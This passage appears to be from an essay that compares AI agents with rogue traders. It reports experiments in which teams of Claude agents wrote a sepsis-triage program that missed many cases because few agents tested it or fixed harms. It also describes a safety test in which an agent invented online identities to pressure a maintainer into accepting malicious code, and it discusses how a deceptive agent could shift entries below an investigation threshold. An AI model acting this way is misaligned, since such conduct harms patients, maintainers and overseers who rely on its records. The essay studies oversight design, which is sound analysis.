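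In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked either alone or in a team made up of a project manager and eight coders who could not talk to one another. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending.

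With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gaps for weaker models ranged from 1 to 36 points. A model's strength did not predict its gap in a second experiment, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that experiment, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

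Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that the program would harm patients, and tried to fix it. In the Mythos Preview runs, teams did all three less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents that might have done so. The coders tended to stay within their own part of the job. Across all the models, these behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between a single agent and a team.

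That percentage is less reliable than it looks because the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgement. A regression of this kind also can't prove that the missing checks caused the harm. The link was weaker for the news recommender, where it held consistently for only one model. All five models were versions of Claude.

Review by a partner, by the other coders or by the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole team and one coder became the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and authority to change any file.

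Société Générale had a similar problem during the eleven days of questions about Kerviel's trades, when nobody was responsible for finding out whether the trades existed. When duties are separated, it seems that somebody still needs to be responsible for the final answer.

But a safety lead who can change any file has the sort of "excessive concentration of powers" that Barings' auditors criticised in Leeson. The agents in these experiments were cooperative, so we can't infer from the results what would happen if the lead itself had something to hide. A company could let the lead test everything and stop the work, but have another agent make changes to the records and give neither of them access to the log.

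### Does "rogue" suggest too much?

Ahmed objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it suits the companies that build AI. If the public believes that agents act autonomously, human responsibility for them seems to disappear. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks such language makes AI harder to control and said that the agents in an incident involving Anthropic "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Kate Crawford, who researches AI at the University of Southern California, uses the term "accountability laundering" for a situation in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each blame someone else.

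Seth's description does not fit every incident. In the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute says the risks appeared "without specific prompting". Still, people had chosen to give the agent internet access.

The worry about blame is justified, and it applies to human traders as well. Société Générale's chairman denied any fault in risk management within days of announcing Kerviel's loss. But calling their traders "rogue" did not protect the banks in the end. The FSA fined UBS, and the court in Versailles cut Kerviel's damages because of Société Générale's own failings. There is even less reason to excuse a company whose AI agent goes wrong, since nobody can fine the agent. Hall held that a manager who chooses a complex trading system over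 a simpler one must answer for any harm caused by the difference between them.

An explanation of how the harm grows also need not mention intent. The false sale of pumps spreads through the records whether the agent lied or misread an e-mail, and Galletti's argument applies to any agent that keeps working after an unexpected action.

In practice, though, a company still needs to know whether an agent is mistaken or concealing something. A mistaken agent will probably repeat its error after the company adds a new check, so the check will catch it. A deceptive one may adapt, as Klein did at Macquarie once he knew the threshold below which nobody had to investigate backdated trades. A company can test for this without deciding what, if anything, the agent wants, by changing the threshold for investigation, letting the agent find out, and seeing whether the suspicious entries move to just below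 the new one.
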